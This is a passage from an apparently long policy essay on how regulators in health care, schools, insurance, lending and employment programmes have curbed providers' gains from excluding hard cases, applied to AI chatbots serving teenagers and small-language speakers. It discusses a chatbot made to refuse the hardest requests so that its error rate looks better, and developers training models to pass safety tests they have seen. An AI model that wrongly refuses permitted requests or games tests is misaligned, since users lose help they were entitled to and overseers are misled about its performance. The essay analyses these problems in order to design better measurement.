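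| From 2008, permanent exclusion | 40.7% | 57.8% |

Treatment increased more in Michigan, where public reporting had not changed, than in New York, so much of New York's increase might have happened anyway. McCabe and colleagues used statewide records, while Bangalore and colleagues used a national sample that gave them 1,063 matched patients in each state, so the McCabe study is somewhat better evidence about the size of the change. Both studies found that New York still treated fewer of these patients than other states did.

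The exclusion also gave doctors a reason to show that a patient qualified for it. According to Zimmet, shock patients in New York became more likely to have right heart catheterisation, a test that could show they met the strict definition. The test became less common among heart-attack patients in general. If doctors also began to classify milder cases as shock, some of the fall in deaths would be due to the new labels rather than better treatment.

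More recent figures suggest that most such patients in New York now get invasive treatment, such as catheterisation, angioplasty or surgery. Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, studied 11 hospitals between 2016 and 2022, where doctors gave such treatment to 87% of patients with shock after a severe type of heart attack. Adi and colleagues think fear of a bad result still plays a role in the other cases, but the reasons doctors recorded most often were doubts about brain damage, the wishes of patients or families, and other illnesses, all of which can be good reasons not to treat a patient invasively.

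For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to leave conversations with suicidal users out of a company's score. The company would then lose less by continuing to talk to them, but the score would no longer measure how well it treated the people who most need protection. Publishing a separate result for those conversations would show this without letting them determine the main score.

### Letting doctors choose whom to exclude

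England let family doctors themselves exclude patients from their performance measures. In 2004 the UK tied a quarter of these doctors' pay to 136 quality indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with controlled blood pressure. Roland explains in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?* that doctors could remove a patient from an indicator for a permitted reason. For example, the patient might be dying, or might have refused the treatment or ignored three invitations to a check-up. The patient stayed on the doctor's list and could still receive care.

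Doran and colleagues (2008) examined these exclusions in 8,105 practices, 96% of those in England, for the year to March 2006. The median exclusion rate was 5.3%, and they concluded that practices rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets, according to Contemporary Pediatrics. But 1% of practices excluded more than 15% of their patients.

There are other signs of some abuse of exclusions. Roland describes a local scheme that paid practices extra for meeting higher targets, which they did largely by excluding more patients. When the government raised the target for flu vaccination, exclusions rose about twice as much as average in practices that had started the year further from the target. Some doctors also told researchers that they used exclusions at the end of the payment year to reach targets they had otherwise missed.

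However, more than half of the patients excluded from one blood-pressure target for diabetics had met it. Excluding them lowered the practice's score, so the doctors are very unlikely to have done it for the money. Roland concludes that there was no large-scale abuse. He helped develop the exclusion rule as an adviser in the pay negotiations, but most of the evidence he cites comes from other researchers.

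Excluded patients tended to be sicker, and those excluded on clinical grounds were more likely to die in the following year. This could mean that doctors spared dying patients pointless treatment, or that some patients missed treatment that would have helped them. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that older and poorer patients were slightly more likely to be excluded.

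Even honest exclusions can make a service look more complete than it is. If a practice has 100 eligible patients, excludes 10 and treats 63, its score is 63 out of 90, or 70%. If full payment requires a score of only 70%, the practice earns it although 37 patients go untreated. In *Mind the gap!* (2008), Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues found that practices' share of the maximum payment exceeded the share of eligible patients who received the care by an average of 13.3 percentage points. About half of that gap came from targets set below 100% and the rest from exclusions.

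The right to exclude may still have kept doctors from dropping patients entirely. Roland cites a report that American doctors in a scheme without this right removed uncooperative patients from their lists. An AI regulator could let companies exclude some conversations for stated reasons, publish how many each company excluded, and inspect those with unusually high rates.

### Counting everyone in the group

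A regulator can limit what a provider gains from excluding people, without deciding which exclusions are legitimate. No Child Left Behind did this by requiring schools to test at least 95% of each group of pupils, and the law that replaced it built the 95% into the calculation of schools' scores. According to the Illinois State Board of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a school must divide its number of proficient pupils by 95% of all pupils or by the number it tested, whichever is higher. The US Office of Elementary and Secondary Education applies this requirement to every subgroup.

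If 60 of 100 pupils would pass a test and 15 of the weakest stay home that day, the pass rate among those tested rises from 60% to 71%. Under the 95% rule, the school's score is 60 out of 95, or 63%, so the school can still gain from five of the absences but not from the other ten. The 5% margin allows for illness and other absences that a school cannot prevent.

*Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* calculates the English doctors' results without any exclusions. It uses the same practices' records but divides by every patient on the register for a disease, including those the doctor excluded. The payment scheme could therefore have published results both with and without exclusions.

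To measure surgical performance, Dranove and colleagues recommend following all patients with an illness, not only those who had a particular operation. An equivalent measure for AI would count every request, including those the system did not answer.

Suppose a chatbot answers all 1,000 requests from a group and fails on 80 of them. The provider then makes it refuse the 300 hardest requests, and it fails on 20 of the remaining 700. Experts judge that any responsible provider should refuse 50 of those 300, for example because they ask for help with self-harm. Answering these 50 accounted for 50 of the original 80 failures.

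| Measure | Answers everything | Refuses the 300 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among answered requests | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 20 of 700 (2.9%) |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| All failures and refusals | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Failures and wrong refusals | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |

The usual error rate falls by nearly two-thirds, but the number of people whom the chatbot fails or wrongly refuses more than triples. A provider that refused only the right 50 requests would reduce that number to 30. A provider's score on this last measure therefore improves with a careful filter and worsens with a crude one.

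It treats a wrong refusal and an unsafe answer as equally bad, but often they aren't. The crude filter prevents 60 failures but causes 250 wrong refusals, so it does more good than harm if a failure is at least 4.2 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. That may well be true for questions about overdoses but not for questions about homework. A regulator would have to choose openly how much weight to give each kind of error, perhaps with different weights for each subject. It would also need people to judge a sample of the refusals, since companies have an interest in calling their own correct.

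Even this measure misses people who never get to make a request. If a company closes all teenagers' accounts, it records no failures or refusals for them. Officials know which pupils belong to each school, but they have no equivalent list of teenagers for each chatbot. The regulator could base the measure on the previous year's teenage users, though that group would become outdated as people change services. A survey of all teenagers would be better but more expensive, and it could not easily show which company was responsible for someone who had never used any of the services.

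### Small groups and chance

As in California's schools, luck can give a provider an undeserved bad score for a small group. In the 2015 angioplasty figures, three of Saratoga Hospital's 87 patients died. Its adjusted death rate was 2.78%, more than twice the state's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56% to 8.11%. With one fewer death, the rate would have been about 1.9%.

One remedy is to judge a provider only when the evidence is clear. *What do the mortality categories show?*, an older Medicare guide, says that Medicare rated a hospital better or worse than the national rate only if the hospital's entire 95% interval was above or below that rate. By a similar test, only five of 62 New York hospitals differed from the state's angioplasty death rate in 2015. Such a test protects providers from bad luck, but it also lets many poor ones be rated average. A very bad result can still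 be detected in a small sample. At University Hospital in Brooklyn, six of 36 bypass patients died, and the hospital's adjusted death rate was significantly above the state's.

Another remedy is to pull a small provider's result towards the average. If a small hospital's own death rate is 5%, the average is 2% and its own result gets a weight of 30%, the estimate is 2.9%. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) points out that small hospitals often have higher death rates because they get less practice, so this method made Medicare's model for heart attacks greatly underestimate their risk. It could also seriously mislead an AI regulator, because pulling a chatbot's result in a small language towards its average for all languages could make the chatbot look safer than it is where tests are scarce. If the regulator pools results at all, it should pool them with those for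 similarly small languages.

Groups defined by combinations of traits are even smaller. La Cava and colleagues examined nearly 199,000 emergency admissions at a large Boston hospital over about eight years, dividing patients by sex, race, age and language. They needed at least 175 patients in each group to detect a difference as large as 20% versus 50% in how often an outcome occurred. Only about 65% of the groups defined by all four traits were that large, and 20% were large enough to detect a difference of 40% versus 50%.

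AI regulators can measure performance more precisely by sending a chatbot more test questions, whereas measures of heart attack care are limited by the number of patients. If a chatbot fails 10% of the time, a test with 100 questions gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 16%. With 2,500 questions, the interval is about 9% to 11%. The extra questions help only if they resemble what members of the group would ask.

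### Similar providers and credit for improvement

Comparing providers that serve similar people is another way to avoid punishing them for whom they serve. Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than a risk model predicts. The penalties fell disproportionately on hospitals with many poor patients, so since October 2018 Medicare has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their Medicare patients who are also on Medicaid, and compared each hospital with the median of its group.

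Suppose a hospital has 5% more readmissions than the model predicts. Under the old rule, Medicare penalised it for the whole 5%. If the median hospital in its peer group is 3% above the prediction, Medicare now penalises it only for the remaining two percentage points. This gives the hospital less reason to avoid poor patients, but it also holds hospitals that treat many of them to a more lenient standard. A regulator can reduce this problem by basing penalties on peer groups while still publishing how each provider compares with all the others.

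Comparing providers with their peers would work badly for many AI services. If all chatbots handle Latvian poorly, each one will look normal, and if only one provider serves a language, there is nothing to compare it with. Peer comparison can help show whether a performance floor is achievable, but it cannot replace the floor.

Credit for improvement helps a provider that starts far below the standard. A speech company that reduces its error rate for children from 25% to 18% gets no credit under a pass-or-fail limit of 10%, and may decide to stop serving them. Under No Child Left Behind's "safe harbor" exception, a group that missed the target could still pass if the share of its pupils who were not proficient fell by a tenth in a year, for instance from 60% to 54%, and it met certain other conditions. The English doctors' scheme gave partial credit by raising payments gradually between a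 lower and an upper threshold.

A company could exploit credit for improvement by deliberately starting with a poor result or by refusing difficult users. In the earlier example, the fall in the error rate from 8% to 2.9% would have looked like excellent progress. A regulator should therefore measure improvement on requests of the same difficulty each year and count wrong refusals as failures. Credit must also expire, or a company could stay below the floor for decades.

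### What a regulator has to observe

These methods require different information, some of it about sensitive traits.

| Method | What the regulator needs | Sensitive information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk adjustment | The result and difficulty of each case | Often age or health | Providers can avoid difficulty that the records miss |
| Exclusions | The number of excluded cases and the reasons | Often health | Providers can relabel cases |
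| Counting everyone | Refusals, closed accounts and people never served | Group membership, even of non-users | It may be unclear who counts |
| Allowing for small samples | The number of cases in each group | Group membership | Poor service to small groups can stay hidden |
| Peer groups | The mix of users at several providers | Income, language or a similar trait | All the peers may be bad |
| Credit for improvement | Comparable results from at least two dates | Group membership at each date | A low start makes progress easier |

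Requiring a company to record its users' skin tone or disability would create privacy risks and make it easier to exclude them. A badly designed audit duty can discourage companies from using such information to improve their products. The US rule on health software requires regular checks only of tools that take protected traits such as race, sex or age as inputs. La Cava and colleagues warn that hospitals may therefore prefer tools without those inputs, even if those tools work less well or less fairly.

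A regulator could instead recruit volunteers from each group, record their traits with their consent, and have them use the service. This would reveal errors and unequal refusals without requiring the company to label its customers, but it would not show how many real users the company had turned away.

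## Making exit costly and service to hard groups affordable

Good measurement keeps a provider from gaining by refusing people, but the provider may still lose money by serving them. In the one-year model, a legislature can respond by raising the exit cost (X), paying the provider more for hard cases, or lowering the fixed cost (K) or the chance of a penalty after improvement (p1).

### Bans on returning to a market

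American health insurers have a duty to serve and face a penalty for leaving. Since 2014, the federal rule in eCFR's *Guaranteed availability of coverage* has required any insurer that sells individual policies in a state to accept everyone there who applies for one. The insurer may limit sign-ups to certain times of year, and it may turn people away if it lacks the doctors or financial reserves to serve more customers. If it turns people away for either of those shortages, it must do so without regard to their health and then stop selling new policies for about six months.

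A companion rule, eCFR's *Guaranteed renewability of coverage*, requires insurers to renew policies except for reasons such as fraud or unpaid premiums. An insurer that ends one product must give 90 days' notice and offer that product's customers its other policies. To leave a state's individual market, it must give 180 days' notice, drop all its individual customers there and stay out for five years.

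The five-year ban mainly deters temporary exits. Suppose an insurer expects to lose $3 million next year and then earn $1 million a year for four years. Without the ban, it would leave for a year and come back. With the ban, it stays, because staying earns it $1 million over the five years and leaving earns it nothing. The ban doesn't deter an insurer that expects to lose money every year, because that insurer has no future profits to give up.

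Insurers still leave despite the ban. *Marketplace Pulse* (Hempstead, 2026) found that the number of US counties with only one insurer on the public marketplaces rose from 72 in 2025 to 145 in 2026, about 5% of all counties. *Tracking Insurer Participation Changes in the ACA Marketplaces in 2027* (Ortaliza, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven insurers had announced by 30 July 2026 that they would leave some or all of their state marketplaces in 2027. One of them, Cigna, had more than 350,000 marketplace customers in 11 states. Extra federal subsidies had expired at the end of 2025, and enrolment had fallen. The ban may have kept more insurers from leaving, but it could not make a shrinking market attractive.

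An insurer can also avoid the ban by leaving a state almost completely, because the ban applies only to insurers that drop every individual policy there. In 2017 Anthem, which sold individual policies in 44 Wisconsin counties, decided to keep a single plan in one county, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. Anthem blamed a volatile market, but keeping one plan would also have spared it the ban. An AI company under a similar rule could keep a bare version of its chatbot in a language and claim that it had never withdrawn.

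### When insurers stopped selling policies for children

The Affordable Care Act, the law behind these rules, protected sick children more than three years before it protected adults. From 23 September 2010, insurers could not refuse a child under 19 because of an existing illness. But families did not have to insure healthy children, and insurers got no extra payment for sick ones. The law also did not require insurers to sell "child-only" policies, which cover a child without a parent. *Child-Only Coverage and the Affordable Care Act* (Keith, Lucia and Corlette, 2012) describes how some insurers stopped selling them.

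This is the clearest precedent for a company that drops minors when a law requires it to treat them better. The insurers feared that parents would wait until a child fell ill before buying a policy, and that the last company still selling would get all the sick children. Suppose 1,000 sick children each cost $10,000 more than their premiums bring in. Ten insurers that share them equally lose $1 million each, but if nine leave, the tenth loses $10 million. Regulators in Kentucky saw one withdrawal lead to the next. Eight of the nine insurers they questioned supported a rule requiring them all to sell to children.

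California passed such a rule within months. *AB 2244* (2010) barred any insurer that did not sell new policies for children from selling new individual policies to anyone for five years. Insurers earned $17 billion a year in the individual market, so refusing to cover children became very costly. Aetna, Anthem Blue Cross, Cigna, Health Net and UnitedHealth announced they would resume sales, according to California Healthline's *New State Law Compels Health Plans To Resume Coverage for Children*. California also limited the insurers' losses by setting enrolment periods and letting them charge sick children up to twice the standard rate.

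By May 2012, insurers were selling child-only policies in all nine states that required them to and in 11 of the 14 places (13 states and Washington, D.C.) that had taken milder steps, so compulsion was often unnecessary. Keith and colleagues did not examine whether families could afford the policies. In Kentucky, whose regulators considered their order a success, only 268 children enrolled in 2012.

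Oregon instead made it cheaper for insurers to stay. Setting enrolment periods had not been enough to keep them selling child-only policies, so the state let them pass the risk of covering a sick child to a fund that all insurers paid into. The seven largest insurers, with more than 90% of the individual market, then sold these policies. AI companies could share the cost of rare but expensive claims in the same way, although a company that pays little for its own failures has less reason to prevent them.

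A duty to accept everyone can fail completely if providers keep losing money. In 1993, Washington State required insurers to accept everyone and required people to buy insurance. According to The Actuary's *Coverage for One and for All?*, the state repealed the requirement to buy two years later but kept the duty to accept. By 1999 it was almost impossible to buy a new individual policy there.

### Accepting costly patients but discouraging them

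An insurer that must accept everyone can still make its policies unattractive to people it does not want to cover. Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017), in *Screening in Contract Design*, looked for this in insurers' lists of covered drugs, which also determine what patients pay for each one.

They first used insurance claims to estimate how profitable patients were after risk adjustment and reinsurance, the payments that compensate insurers for costly customers. The payments worked well for most patients. For example, patients taking one type of chest pain drug cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000. But patients taking multiple sclerosis drugs such as Copaxone cost $61,000 on average and brought in only $47,000.

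Geruso and colleagues then compared the drug lists of all 2015 marketplace plans with those of large employers that insure their own workers, which cover the same diseases but have no similar reason to deter patients. For the 5% of drug types whose users were most unprofitable, marketplace plans were about 30 percentage points more likely to restrict access, for example by charging patients a share of the price or requiring approval in advance. They restricted even cheap drugs if their users were unprofitable for other reasons, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save money on drugs.

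The study had no data on which plans patients chose, so it cannot show how many the restrictions drove away. Patients who stayed could still face thousands of dollars in extra costs. Federal rules already prohibited benefit designs that discourage people with significant health needs from enrolling, but the insurers' lists matched the financial incentive anyway.

A chatbot company required to admit teenagers could likewise give them a slow model, a long sign-up form and constant interruptions. A duty to serve therefore needs a minimum quality standard, and someone has to test the version that the protected group gets.

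### Penalties for leaving can discourage entry

Suppose a company would have to spend $1 million to launch a chatbot in a small language, with an even chance of $3 million in revenue or none. Its expected profit is $0.5 million. A penalty of more than $1 million for closing a failed service would make the expected profit negative, so the company would have reason not to launch. Speakers of the language would then have no chatbot, but withdrawal statistics would miss this because the service never existed.

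A ban on returning discourages entry less than a fine does, because it has no effect on a company that fails and doesn't want to come back. Five insurers announced plans to enter new state marketplaces in 2027 despite the five-year ban, but there is no comparison to show how many others the ban deterred. A legislature could reduce the deterrent effect by exempting a service until it has, say, 100,000 users in the group. That would protect experiments while still covering companies that many people depend on.

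### Required and rewarded drug studies in children

Drug companies once had little reason to test medicines in children, who are a small market for most drugs. The United States now has two laws that encourage such tests, which an FDA presentation compares:

| | Pediatric Research Equity Act | Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | Required | Voluntary |
| Reward | None | Six more months of exclusivity |
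| Uses studied | Only those approved for the drug | May include new uses |
| Rare diseases | Mostly exempt | Included |

The extra six months of protection from cheaper copies covers the drug's use by adults as well as children, so the reward can be large. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated in 2007, for a sample of nine drugs, that the median company gained $134 million after paying for the studies, while the least successful lost about $9 million. The reward depends on a drug's sales, not on how much children need it, so a company earns far more from a popular adult drug than from a rarely used one that might save children's lives.

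Together the two laws have added information about children to more than 1,000 drug labels. But fewer than half of the drugs approved from 2015 to 2021 had to be tested in children, according to Healio's *Half of newly approved drugs exempt from pediatric testing* (2024). The required testing is also slow. Only 10% of the drugs had completed testing in children before approval, and 41% of the trials still under way were late, by a median of three years (MedPath's *Limited Pediatric Testing for Newly Approved Drugs*).

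Companies can also obtain waivers. An FDA tally lists 1,669 waivers granted because studies were impossible or highly impracticable, and 386 granted for all other reasons. Many of these are sensible. For example, an Alzheimer's drug can't be tested on children with the disease because children don't get it. Postponements are also easy to get. The FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products had granted 43 of 49 requests for more time by the end of 2025, according to *CBER Pediatric Study Deferrals and Deferral Extensions*.

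Pediatric testing is delayed partly because of a rule that makes withdrawal less likely. The FDA can approve a drug for adults while the children's studies continue, so requiring those studies gives a company little reason to abandon the drug. If the agency refused to approve any drug without data on children, adults would wait longer and companies might give up on some drugs altogether. Legislators have tried to tighten the rules without going that far. AJMC's *Substantial delays in postapproval pediatric testing for new drugs* describes a 2024 bill that would have ended the exemption for rare diseases. MichBio's *Give Kids a Chance* describes another bill, which authorises enforcement against companies that miss their obligations and have not made a serious effort to meet them.

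An AI regulator could copy the link to the adult market. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly with children or in small languages might, for instance, get faster access to government contracts. The reward would have to depend on the quality of the tests and on the company keeping the service open to that group afterwards. The drug laws reward or require only research, so a company can learn that its product works badly for children and do nothing to improve it.

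### Paying more for people who are hard to help

In 2011 the UK government launched the Work Programme, which paid contractors to find jobs for long-term unemployed people. To stop contractors from concentrating on the easiest cases, the government divided participants into nine payment groups. The most a contractor could earn for one person ranged from about £3,700 in the lowest-paid group to £13,700 for people who had recently been on a disability benefit. Contractors received most of the money only after someone had kept a job for three or six months, and they received further payments if the person stayed in work.

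Contractors could not refuse the people the government sent them, but they could "park" them by giving them almost no help. Researchers who interviewed contractors' staff for the government found that contractors did this and that the payment groups had little influence on who got attention. In 2014 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that contractors planned to spend 54% less on each harder-to-help participant than they had promised in their bids. Results for people on disability benefits later improved but remained far below those for other participants.

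The higher payments probably failed because they depended on success. Suppose that £1,000 of help raises a disabled person's chance of a lasting job from 5% to 8%. If the contractor receives £13,700 for each success, the help brings in an extra £411 on average, which is less than it costs. Suppose also that £300 of help raises a recently employed person's chance from 30% to 40%. If the contractor receives £4,400 for each success, that help brings in an extra £440 on average, which is more than it costs. The contractor therefore does better by helping the recently employed person, even though a success with the disabled person pays about three times as much.

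The groups were also crude, because the government defined them mainly by age and type of benefit. A homeless person with an addiction could be in the same group as someone who had just lost an office job. A larger payment for the whole group would have rewarded contractors for helping the second person.

For AI, a government could pay part of a subsidy based on the service a company provides, such as conversations in a small language that independent speakers judge adequate. This would raise the margin (m) even if the company cannot guarantee a good outcome. It would also give the company a reason to generate pointless conversations, so the government would need to cap payments per user.

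### Judging effort instead of results

As with the state chatbot laws, careful work lowers p1 under a duty to take reasonable measures but may not under a duty to rule out harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difference for accidents in general in 1980. People who pay only when they were careless take care, but have no reason to do less of the activity that causes harm. People who pay for all the harm they cause take care and also do less of the activity, which for an AI provider can mean withdrawing the service.

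Suppose a chatbot earns $1 million a year from teenagers after its maker has paid for all reasonable safeguards, and the remaining failures cause $1.5 million of harm. The company keeps serving teenagers under a reasonable-measures duty but withdraws if it must pay for all the harm. If the teenagers value the chatbot at $3 million more than they pay for it, society is worse off when the company withdraws. If they value it at only $0.2 million more, the reasonable-measures duty keeps a service open that does more harm than good. The duty is therefore a good choice for a homework assistant that sometimes fails, but a poor one for a product that is dangerous even when its maker is careful.

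Governments can also phase in a duty. A limit on errors in recognizing children's speech might start at 20% and fall to 10% over three years, which gives companies time to collect recordings and benefit from falling AI costs. Children get a worse service in the meantime. Yearly targets are better than a single distant deadline, because regulators can tell from a missed early target which companies are not trying.

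A *safe harbour* is a set of steps that a company can take to be sure, or nearly sure, that it has complied. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gives a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks. This certainty matters most to small companies, which cannot afford a long dispute about what "reasonable" means. But a company that has completed the listed steps has little reason to do more, even if better methods appear.

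### What fair-lending examinations changed

American lenders have decades of experience with both effects. Laws from the 1960s and 1970s forbid them to discriminate by race, sex and other traits. Federal regulators have also treated a lending model as discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group without a business justification, even if nobody intended it. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues from the non-profit Upturn and several other institutions interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders comply.

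Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a fair lending team, and almost all believed that regulators expected them to test their models for discrimination. Firms not covered by fair lending laws often have no such team. Interviewees said lenders did this work mainly because of routine examinations, in which regulators inspect a lender's practices without waiting for a complaint, and they worried less about lawsuits. One lawyer said the firm would not review its models at all if there were no legal risk.

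If a model produced a large gap between groups, many lenders searched for a less discriminatory one that predicted repayment about as well. Some built thousands of alternative models and accepted a 1% to 2% loss in performance to get a smaller gap. Most removed one input at a time and retrained the model, a method several interviewees considered useless for modern AI. Some lenders accepted no loss in performance, so they could reject almost any fairer model. Others did not test common types of model because they were confident they could justify them.

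Vague expectations gave some teams room to try better methods and gave others an excuse to do the minimum. Clear guidance had mixed effects too. Lenders mostly lack records of their customers' race, and a federal agency published a free method of estimating it from surnames and addresses. The method made testing much easier and became the industry standard, but it also gave lenders a reason not to collect more accurate information from customers, since the regulator already accepted the estimates.

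The interviews do not represent all lenders, as Black and colleagues acknowledge. No interviewee came from a small institution, and people who work on compliance may describe it too favourably. The study did not measure how much discrimination fell or whether lenders avoided certain customers. It is good evidence that examinations make companies set up teams and procedures, but weaker evidence that borrowers benefited.

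Examinations also depend on who is in power. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the main regulators, removed liability for unintended discrimination from its lending rule. An AI regulator with similar discretion could suddenly change a company's p0 and p1, which makes investments that take years to pay off harder to justify.

### Sharing the cost of small languages

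If ten companies each record the same language, they pay for the same work ten times. A public dataset lets all of them avoid most of that cost. In the earlier example of a language with 200,000 users, K was $1.5 million, and recordings and human judges accounted for half of it. If the public paid for that half, the company would lose $0.35 million a year by improving the chatbot and $0.3 million by leaving. It would still leave, but a further subsidy of just over $50,000 would make improving the chatbot the better choice. Without the shared data, the subsidy would have to exceed $0.8 million.

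India's Bhashini programme, a government scheme launched in 2022, pays for data and language tools in the 22 languages listed in the country's constitution. One product is IndicVoices, a public collection of everyday speech. In 2024 Javed, Nawale and colleagues reported that it contained 7,348 hours of recordings from 16,237 people, and they used it to build the first speech recogniser that covers all 22 languages. Measuring a recogniser's errors requires transcripts, and they had transcribed only 1,639 hours, with a median of 73 hours per language.

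IndicVoices shows that a public programme can provide data that the market had not produced. It is harder to establish whether this has led companies to support more languages, because they were adding languages anyway. Some of the 22 languages have tens of millions of speakers, so the result may not apply to a language with 200,000.

Common safety tests can save money in the same way and make results comparable. But developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, so MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes practice questions for its AILuminate safety test and keeps the official ones secret. Someone also has to write new questions for each language, since a translated English question about suicide may miss the expressions that speakers use.

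Subsidies are more direct, but a government may pay companies that would have served the language anyway. To limit this, it can hold an auction in which companies bid the smallest payment they would accept to provide the service for, say, five years. The United States did this for rural internet service in 2020. The winning bids came to $9.2 billion, but regulators later rejected some of the largest winners and others backed out. Paying for AI services in instalments, after independent tests, would at least reduce the money lost on companies that cannot deliver.

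### Which instruments could apply to a global AI service

Insurers need a licence in every state where they sell, and a state can threaten to revoke it. Most AI services need no licence, and a company without staff or assets in a country may ignore a penalty for leaving it. A country with a large market can still make access to one part of its market depend on serving another, as California did with children's and adults' insurance. A small country probably can't do this unless it acts with others.

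A general duty to serve would also face legal objections. American companies could argue that a duty to converse with certain users forces them to speak, and courts have not settled that question. The EU's 2018 geo-blocking regulation, which covers many online services, already limits discrimination between customers from different member states. But it does not require a company to offer its service in Latvian, and it allows a company to block customers when necessary to comply with the law.

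Conditions on public contracts are easier to defend, because no company has to bid. A school system could buy AI tutors only from companies that support pupils with disabilities and all the main languages spoken at its schools. A company that stopped serving any of these groups would then lose the value of the contract. Such conditions will not influence a companion app that has no public-sector customers, and many legislators would prefer such an app to exclude minors anyway.

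Nearly any company can give notice before withdrawing a service, since it can message its users. Character.AI gave minors less than a month before it ended open-ended chat, while insurers must give 90 or 180 days. A longer period would let people save their conversations and find an alternative, and let a regulator ask other companies to accept those users. A notice requirement needs an exception for dangerous features, because no company should have to keep a chatbot that encourages self-harm running for another three months. The company could close such a feature immediately and direct users to a crisis line.

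Giving notice costs a company little, so requiring it will rarely prevent a withdrawal. Requiring a fallback, such as access to a human, can do more. In 2022 the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommended that people be able to reach a human where appropriate. A company with millions of non-paying users could not replace its chatbot with staff, but a hospital, bank or public office that uses AI to deal with its own customers often could.

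Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 enquiries a year in a small language, and an interpreter costs $8 per enquiry. If the law requires the office to answer them with or without a chatbot, dropping the language from its chatbot would cost $80,000 a year in interpreters. The office would save money by paying a supplier $50,000 for a version that has passed safety tests in that language. With only 5,000 enquiries, interpreters would cost $40,000, so the office would do better to use them instead. The speakers would lose the chatbot but could still apply for their benefits.
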